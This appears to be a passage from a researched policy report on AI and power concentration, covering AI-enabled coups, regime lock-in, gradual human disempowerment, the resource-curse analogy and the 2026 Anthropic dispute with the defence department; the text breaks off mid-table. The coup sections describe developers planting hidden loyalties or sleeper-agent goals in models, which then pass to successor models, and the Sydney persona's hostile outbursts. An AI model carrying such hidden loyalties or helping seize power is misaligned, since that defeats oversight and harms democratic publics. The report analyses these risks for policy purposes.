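Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that sabotage will happen whether or not anyone approves of it, and that having rules for it is better than having none. Root's model lends some support to this, because the United States and China end up sabotaging each other in a single encounter. But states that meet repeatedly may be able to reach a better outcome. Brundage suggests threatening to act against a state that has broken a clear, agreed safety standard, which is easier to interpret than a threat to strike whenever a rival seems to be getting too far ahead. States would first have to agree on such a standard, and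 they have not yet done so.

### Promising not to use the advantage

The commitment problem would disappear if the leading state could bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage for "trampling", which means threatening another country's survival. The paper does not cover proposals to prevent such an advantage from arising. It stresses that convincing rivals would serve American interests, since even a war that the United States won would probably be extremely damaging. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

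A promise by itself is worth little. One way to strengthen it is "tying hands", which means arranging to pay a price for breaking it. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why this might fail with AI:

- The power shift problem. A penalty that deters the United States today may look trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait for its advantage and then break it. Other states would have little chance to punish it afterwards, and American voters might not mind.
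- The type shift problem. Even if today's leaders are sincere, others will replace them, and having overwhelming power might change anybody's intentions.

They therefore see more promise in what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They also consider writing respect for sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, building hardware that keeps certain capabilities out of AI systems, and changing the rules on who can authorise a war. Some of their stronger ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

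Uncertainty makes a rival easier to reassure, so the United States needs only modest credibility while doubts remain, but much more as a lead becomes obvious. A rival may doubt that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to trample the rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 40%, which makes its chance of being trampled 10%. If an attack were sure to prevent this but would harm the rival 15% as much as being trampled, the rival would wait. If the rival then became certain that a decisive advantage was possible, the chance of being trampled would rise to 20%, and it would attack unless the United States could lower the 40% to below 30%. If it also became certain that the United States would get the advantage, that figure would have to fall below 15%.

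This is a reason to start early, when fairly modest measures might be enough. Washington and Beijing could give such assurances through the channel for AI incidents and the wider dialogue they announced in September 2026. The assurances should cover more than governments' plans for their own armies, since a rival may not distinguish between the American state and American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American power. A company that announced it was close to superintelligence could therefore undo some of the reassurance its government had offered.

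## Seizing power with AI: the AI-enabled coup

An overwhelming lead in AI could threaten the leading country itself as well as foreign governments, because whoever controls the strongest systems could use them against their own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research nonprofit Forethought, that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

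### Why coups have needed many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army didn't intervene. But those battalions had to obey, and the new rulers then needed officials to run the country and workers to keep it going. An officer who expects to act alone has little reason to attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely face even an attempt because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

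Refusals have stopped powerful people before. In August 1991, three Soviet commanders reportedly agreed to block any orders from the coup plotters. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left their posts. The next official in line obeyed, but Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor after a public outcry and resigned within a year.

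A large plot is hard to keep secret. If each member independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 8% with 50 members (0.95^50) and 77% with five. AI could reduce the number of people involved, and the copies of a model that replaced them would not act independently. Copies with the same training and instructions will probably all respond alike, so using a thousand would add little risk of exposure compared with using one. For the same reason, if a model reliably refused to help with a coup, every copy would refuse.

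### Three ways to do without supporters

AI would have to be much more capable than it is today to enable a coup. The Forethought report is about systems that outperform the best human experts at military research, hacking, political strategy and other skills useful for taking power. "Loyalty" in such a system means only that it puts one person's orders ahead of the law and anyone else's orders.

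An office-holder could obtain loyal AI openly. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots would then follow some illegal orders. Nobody would need to have planned a coup, and the request would have sounded reasonable, since a head of state often does have authority over the army. The same could happen in a civil service where AI replaces officials who might have refused an order or told a journalist about it.

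A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Researchers have built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought such deception was still crude and easy to find, and would be very hard to slip into a prominent model unnoticed. They worry about a later stage, when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and few people check the results. A model with a hidden loyalty could then pass it on to the next one. By the time an army tested the version it was buying, the loyalty might have passed through several generations of models, and the army's inspectors might have weaker AI than the company.

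In the remaining route, a few people have exclusive access to much better AI than everybody else's. They could use it to break into military computer systems, develop weapons, or win elections and then dismantle the checks on their power, all without needing AI inside the army or the civil service. Exclusive access would also make the other routes easier. For example, a company head whose AI staff obeyed only him could have them build AI with hidden loyalties that no outsider could detect.

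Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to raise the risk of ordinary coups through job losses, polarisation and international tension. They cite research that links such upheaval to coups and to backsliding, in which a leader gradually removes the checks on his power from within the political system. Riots over AI might do little lasting damage themselves but lead to lock-in by giving a leader an excuse to claim emergency powers and hastily deploy AI loyal to him.

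### What a lead of months is worth

The faster AI progresses, the larger the lead a company gains by keeping its best model to itself for a given number of months. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, keeping a model internal for four months puts its users about 5 points ahead of the public. If AI research sped up fivefold, the same delay would put them 23 points ahead, which is more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released 14 months apart.

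Concentration between projects means that few organisations can build the best models. Rising costs increase this concentration, and so would a government decision to merge development into one national project. Automated research could also increase it if the first company to automate its research then improved faster than its rivals and widened its lead.

Concentration inside a project means few people in an organisation can use its best model freely. When the report came out, many employees of AI companies had access to versions with few safeguards. Companies may restrict that access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption, citing productivity or national security. Employees would also lose access if AI took over their jobs.

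Measures of market concentration don't show how access to AI is distributed within each company. An industry of five equally good developers would look competitive, but if only one person in each could use its best model without supervision, five people would have abilities nobody else had. A rule that gave auditors and employees the same access as the chief executive would help with this even if only one company remained, while breaking up a dominant company would not.

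### Could a regime last forever?

Most regimes that began with a coup have not lasted, so a coup would be an existential catastrophe only if AI changed that. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists what has ended stable regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new values that spread with technological or social change, and revolt from within.

AI might remove several of these causes. When a ruler dies, his successor may want something else, but a computer can store a detailed description of the ruler's aims and copy it without error. Strikes and desertion would do little to weaken a government whose workers and soldiers are machines. The ruler could also do without the allies who helped him take power, who are often best placed to remove him. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost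 any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

This is a claim about what is possible, and it sets a very high standard. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting 34 years and about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Weakening one cause of collapse would not be enough. If machines ended the danger of revolt and succession but left a 0.5% yearly chance of foreign conquest, half of such regimes would still fall within about 140 years.

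Of the causes that end dictatorships, foreign intervention is probably the hardest to remove. The coup would have to happen in a country that could use AI to dominate all other countries, or the dictatorship would have to spread to the rest of the world in some other way. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would make such dominance less likely. A dictatorship that held one country for centuries while others stayed free would be terrible, but it would not determine the future of humanity.

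Some people who take lock-in seriously have admitted how uncertain it is. The blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in its writer's own case that this century may be the most important in history. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden's team has since supplied a long analysis, but nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years. Its stability would also depend on AI systems continuing to do what their makers intended, which researchers cannot yet guarantee for even a single model.

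### Facial recognition and protest in China

The closest evidence on whether AI strengthens a regime comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They identified 28,023 contracts, out of nearly three million, in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

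A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) led its security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Whether the purchases worked is harder to establish, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, thunder, rain and other local conditions helped to predict whether a given prefecture would have unrest too. A statistical procedure chose the useful predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations, which gave the researchers a measure of protest-prone weather. They then checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Their basic estimate was

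effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

AI here means the stock that security agencies had built up by the previous quarter, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with average AI and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with AI one standard deviation above average. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI and cameras together reduced the effect by more than half.

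The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from about no reduction to a reduction of about half. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it falls just short of statistical significance. But AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside the security services made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect well-run or technically advanced local governments.

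Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the claim that machines can replace some of the people a ruler depends on. Spending on repression also helped to pay for better AI. Firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers.

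All this concerns a government that was already in power and still needed officers to make arrests, so it is weak evidence about coups. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought publicly over who decides how a powerful AI system is used. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)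 says that on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a "significant supply chain risk". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

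Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company because the law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The law in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

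The government's case has some merit. An elected government answers to voters, unlike Anthropic, and a commander has to know what a weapon will do. The court accepted that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because of how Anthropic had trained it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, was glad that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A developer that can train a model to refuse could also train it to serve the wrong person, which is the danger of hidden loyalties. However, Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage.

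Both uses that Anthropic ruled out matter to the argument about coups, since surveillance helps a ruler find opponents and autonomous weapons let a ruler use force without soldiers' consent. A limit to "lawful" uses offers less protection when the government making the request also greatly influences what counts as lawful. Seventeen former national security officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to such a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

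On 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

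The dispute is more useful as a test of one safeguard than as evidence of a plot, since nothing in these rulings suggests that anyone was planning to seize power. Davidson and colleagues had recommended contract terms partly because a government cannot change them alone. Hegseth could not make Anthropic change its terms, but he could stop buying from it and make his contractors stop too. A supplier's refusal therefore protects the public only if other suppliers also refuse or the government cannot do without that supplier's product. Buying from several companies, which the same report recommends as protection against hidden loyalties, makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore.

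### Would rivals, armies and courts prevent it?

Competition is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon have exclusive access to the best AI. The leading companies are close in capability, and open-weight models have followed within months. If several companies had similar systems, they could watch one another and help the government defend itself. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but they think a serious risk would remain with several. Competition seems least useful against a head of state with loyal military AI, because a rival company's AI cannot countermand orders to a robot army.

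An AI-enabled coup would face significant physical obstacles. Robots that can replace soldiers do not yet exist in large numbers, factories take time to build, and someone could cut the power to the data centres that run the AI. Armies are also cautious about handing weapons to machines. These obstacles make a coup by a private company's secret robot army look unlikely. They matter less if a government buys the robots itself, and it would not have to replace its whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup.

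Courts and constitutions can stop a leader who openly breaks the law, but one with far better legal and political advice than his opponents might never need to break it. He could enforce existing laws mainly against his enemies, using AI to do work that governments have usually lacked the staff for. He would still need voters, judges or legislators to go along with him, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how much better than a skilled politician AI could become at persuading them.

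Safeguards could also create new dangers. A military AI that refuses orders it judges illegal has the final say over the use of force, which is alarming if its makers have misjudged its goals. Training it to defer to a committee would avoid this, but the committee could then use it to stage a coup. Spreading the strongest systems widely prevents any one group from having exclusive access, but it also gives terrorists a better chance of getting them. Having more independent developers may also make the race to build AI more dangerous.

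Davidson and colleagues would therefore vary access by ability. They would make political strategy and general office skills public where possible. AI that excels at hacking would go first to the people who defend critical systems, and several government bodies would supervise military research without making it public. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires separating abilities that often come together in one model. For instance, finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in.

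### What the proposed remedies assume

The report recommends setting rules about what AI may do, enforcing them by technical means, and spreading knowledge and authority more widely. Each recommendation relies on an assumption that may be false.

| Proposal | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | AI can recognise a coup, even when officials disagree about what is legal |
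| Have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties | Developers share their training data and code, and the checkers have AI nearly as good as theirs |
| Log all use of the strongest models, and require several people to approve risky work | Executives accept limits on themselves |
| Buy military AI from several developers, and let nobody command enough of it for a coup | Several developers stay close to the lead |
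| Share capabilities with auditors, legislators and other parties | The people who get access don't leak or misuse them |
| Avoid a single national AI project, or put it under several public bodies | Fear of foreign rivals doesn't override these limits |

Davidson and colleagues concede that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They still expect the protections to help, because many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not work for years to create one. This seems plausible, but they do not estimate how many potential plotters are like this. They also do not estimate the overall risk, so their report cannot settle whether merging AI developers to slow a race would do more harm than good.

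The rules also have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup. That may be hard if the ability arrives quickly, and companies will resist measures that slow their work. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will agree to limits while none of them knows who might be in a position to take over. That hope is more realistic today than it would be once one president or chief executive had sole control of the best system, because that person would know they stood to lose from the limits.

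## Losing influence gradually as AI replaces human work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without anyone planning it, and without a coup, a war or an AI turning against its developers. Companies, officials and consumers would hand tasks to AI because it was cheaper or better, and each decision might be sensible on its own. Eventually the economy, culture and government could run without people, and whoever was in charge would have little practical reason to look after them.

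### Why institutions have looked after people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI did most of the work, households would earn and spend less, and companies would produce more for other buyers, such as the operators of data centres.

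Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, since one that keeps people in every decision may lose to a faster rival. Employers also face payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers but not to machines. And people may stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay from Oxford's economics department, gives the example of a Google DeepMind system that went from matching the median entrant in programming contests to beating 85% of entrants. Students who read this may decide not to learn to code. The next group of entrants would then be weaker, and the same system would beat more of them without improving.

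Ideas have also needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, select and pass on text, so a harmful belief might spread without a healthy community to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out the same personality in models from other companies. But Sydney did little harm and spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

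Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. That need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictators have to keep their security forces loyal. AI could reduce that need, because taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and machines could do much of the policing and paperwork. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need another AI's help to challenge a decision.

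Most pensioners no longer work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who fund their pensions and expect to retire themselves, so their case doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

### How losses in one area spread to others

Governments can regulate companies, and voters can replace governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so make it easier to replace more workers.

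Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, its citizens depend on it more, while it depends on them less. If it restricts manipulative AI content, it gains control over what people may say and read. Giving voters more power over the government would help with both problems but would also make the government more vulnerable to whoever can manipulate voters.

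People might become richer as AI replaces their work and still lose influence. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and most of the economy eventually serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

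Relative disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe, since most people today already live with almost no say over the world economy. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss because humanity as a whole could no longer direct resources to its own ends. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder view among other experts, that AI may replace nearly all workers but people would still take part in the economy as consumers and owners of capital. The two views differ partly on whether property would protect people who had no other leverage.

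The argument depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. If Charles Jones is right that a few tasks will delay automation for decades, some workers will stay indispensable for that long. They would keep their leverage but might not use it to help anyone else.

### Many small harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as an AI system seizing control. An accumulative one comes from many lesser harms that wear down a society until it can no longer recover from a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her example of a "perfect storm", in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights slowly converge and end in an irreversible collapse.

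A hypothetical example shows why such a risk is easy to miss. Suppose the chance of an irreversible collapse starts at 0.1% a year and AI's harms raise it by a tenth each year. The total risk is under 6% after 20 years but 69% after 50, compared with 5% after 50 years if the annual chance had stayed at 0.1%. No single year's harm would look decisive, and a government that judged each new use of AI separately might approve them all.

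The example assumes that harms add up and that nobody repairs the damage. Societies do repair some damage, for instance by passing laws after a scandal, so how much accumulates depends on the difference between the rate of harm and the rate of repair. Faster AI development widens that difference if it increases the harms without speeding up the repairs.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion from economic incentives. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then cut jobs up through the ranks until only a few executives remain, or none. The recent fall in hiring of young Americans for jobs exposed to AI fits the first stage, although remote work may explain part of it. Drago and Laine argue that once AI does the work, governments and companies gain nothing from educating people, paying them or keeping them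 healthy.

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state gets much of its income from such a resource and little from taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to make them productive. Drago and Laine think AGI would put every government in this position.

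Oil income does not always lead to neglect, however. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced, since a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to win support by providing schools and clinics.

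Carvalho describes how the owners of AI could separate themselves from everyone else more completely than the rulers of oil-rich states have. A family that owns a car factory today has to sell cars to pay for food, clothes and staff, and the government can tax those sales and wages. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The family would need nobody else, whereas even a feudal lord needed peasants and a blacksmith. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it assumes robots far more capable than today's.

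These accounts differ on who would end up with power. In Carvalho's essay, it is a small human elite. Drago and Laine also expect people to keep control of the most powerful organisations, at least for a while, so the intelligence curse could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, because nobody could supervise so much work at such speed.

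### Does oil make governments less democratic?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first careful statistical test of the political side of the resource curse. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He ran regressions to test whether states that relied more on oil were less democratic, after adjusting for other influences such as Islam. The adjustment mattered because ten of the 15 most oil-reliant states were in the Middle East, where nearly all governments were authoritarian and might have been so even without oil.

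Ross found that oil hindered democracy. According to Developing World Politics' *The paradox of plenty and democracy* (2012), the effect also appeared outside the Middle East and in countries with fairly small oil exports, and it was strongest in poor states. Nonfuel minerals had a similar effect.

Ross examined three explanations for how oil might hinder democracy and found tentative support for them. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say in government. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as new kinds of jobs, that usually help democracy. The explanation about taxes matters most for AI, but it is open to doubt. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

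Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because oil makes up a large share of an economy that has little else. A corrupt government that ruins its farms and factories will look reliant on oil even if its corruption came first. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. A simple version of this approach is

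democracy = α + β × oil

where each country has its own α, which absorbs lasting features such as its culture or colonial history. β then measures whether the same country becomes less democratic as its oil income rises. Haber and Menaldo found no such effect in the long run, and some of their results pointed the other way.

But a long data series combines periods in which different people received the oil money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until many producing countries nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil was associated with less democracy after these nationalisations, but not before. To separate cause from effect, Kristopher Ramsay (2011) used natural disasters that changed the price of oil as an instrument, and also found that oil income made governments less democratic.

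This research suggests that oil harms democracy mainly when the government controls the income. The institutions a country had before it found oil also matter. *The Intelligence Curse* cites work by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the standard example of a country that avoided this harm, had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

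### How AI income differs from oil income

Economists usually define a rentier state as one where foreigners pay money directly to the government and only a few people are involved in producing that income. AI companies also employ few people for their income, but they sell to customers at home as well as abroad, and the money goes to the companies before any reaches the government. The table lists the main differences.

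| Question | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the income? | The state, in many producing countries | Mostly private companies |
| Can rivals offer the same product? | Only if they have deposits too | Often within months, so far |
| Can owners move profits abroad? | The deposit stays where it is | Easily, through patents and software rights |
| How long does it last? | Until the oil or the demand runs out | Indefinitely, and it keeps improving |
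| Whom does it make less necessary? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, workers and possibly soldiers and officials |

Andersen and Ross's result suggests that private ownership could weaken the curse, at least at first. A rich AI industry frees a government from depending on its citizens only if the government gets the money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine propose watching for rich countries' revenue to shift toward the pattern of these oil producers as a sign that the curse is taking hold.

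If the companies keep the money, they may gain the political influence instead. Carvalho imagines a company threatening to cut off its AI from a firm or country that can no longer work without it. This threat would be weak if a rival sold equally good AI. Unlike the owner of an oil well, an AI company may also have to spend billions on new models to stay ahead. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would reduce the danger, but thinks profits and power might then move to the companies that build products on top of the models.

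Competition between AI companies would not protect jobs, however. Ten companies selling cheap AI could replace at least as many workers as one company selling it at a high price. Concentration matters a great deal to Carvalho's argument about corporate power, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that AI replace human work. Breaking up the leading companies would therefore do little to prevent the loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

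The last row of the table shows the biggest reason to think that AI could be worse than oil. Saudi Arabia's rulers can't ignore everyone, because they still need people to staff the army and ministries. No oil state has been able to do without human soldiers and officials, so the oil data provide no direct evidence about a state that could.

### Taxing AI while voters still have power

Voters in democracies could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing the money while they still have leverage. The tax needed looks manageable if AI makes the economy grow. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. AI then triples output to 300 but cuts the workers' share to 10%, so they receive 30. A tax of about 11% on the other 270 would replace what they lost. The tax would have to be about 22% if output only doubled, and 56% if it didn't grow. Carvalho thinks output could even shrink if people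 lost their skills and incomes.

Most governments would find the tax harder to collect than these figures suggest. An American AI company could hold its patents in a tax haven and charge its foreign branches for using them, so that the branches reported little profit. Countries might also cut their taxes to attract the industry.

Keeping the arrangement in place would be harder still. Voters face a version of the commitment problem that can lead states to war. A government can promise everyone a generous income today, but people will need some way to enforce that promise once the government no longer depends on their work and taxes. Elections are one way, as they help protect pensioners' incomes now, if they remain free and voters can still judge what the government is doing.

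Owning assets might be safer than relying on a yearly payment. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for every citizen, and a country could build a similar fund of shares in AI companies while voters could still insist on it. If the fund were held in individual accounts, it would be harder for a government to take back than a benefit, although property rights depend on courts and police. Norway had an easier task than a country facing AGI would have, because most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes.

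The writers who warn of gradual disempowerment mostly want to preserve people's leverage as well as their income. Drago and Laine favour AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and AI that individuals control themselves. Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy one company can control. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lottery, which would make it harder for rich donors to pick them. Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

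### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these accounts leave out organised resistance. In his reading, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes things worse but none that would hold the process back. Machine-breakers attacked textile machinery in 1811 and threshing machines in 1830, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

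Jedlička expects societies to divide. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI would defend it, and people who had lost work or independence would oppose it. The results would vary by region, since the European Union protects workers more strongly and China controls companies more tightly. These differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists, if enough people act as though it is about to arrive. He calls this a "social singularity".

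In the invented example of accumulating harms, the 50-year risk would fall from 69% to about 21% if resistance stopped the hazard from growing after 20 years. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power.

Kulveit and colleagues think that a government with advanced AI could prevent revolt by predicting unrest and stopping it early. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who grants welfare under threat of revolt can withdraw it once the threat has passed, and that cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. Governments still seem far from this level of control, since facial recognition in China appears to have reduced unrest only partly.

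People may also not resist a change that is slow and comfortable. Farm labourers shared a grievance against threshing machines and could smash them. People whose influence shrinks while their incomes rise have no such grievance or target. Carvalho fears that personalised entertainment and AI companions would distract many people who might otherwise protest.

Speed can therefore both raise and lower the risk of this kind of catastrophe. Slower change gives legislators time to set up funds and write protections, but it may never cause enough alarm for them to do so. A sudden loss of jobs would probably lead people to protest while employers and armies still needed them and a strike could still do damage.

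That unrest could lead to reform. Carvalho cites research arguing that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes. But local governments in China reacted to unrest by buying more surveillance technology. A frightened government with better AI might also replace its unreliable police and officials, which would speed up the loss of influence that people were protesting against.

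## The attempts of 2026 to slow AI development

Legislators will have extra time to write protections only if somebody is able to slow AI down. In 2026 several people with that power decided that AI called for more caution, and some of them acted. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to talk. These steps changed how companies test and guard their models much more than they changed the pace of improvement.

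### What experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

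The experts worked from a list of 24 risks and rated those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or locked in authoritarian rule. The experts did this first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks the experts rated most severe.

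| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
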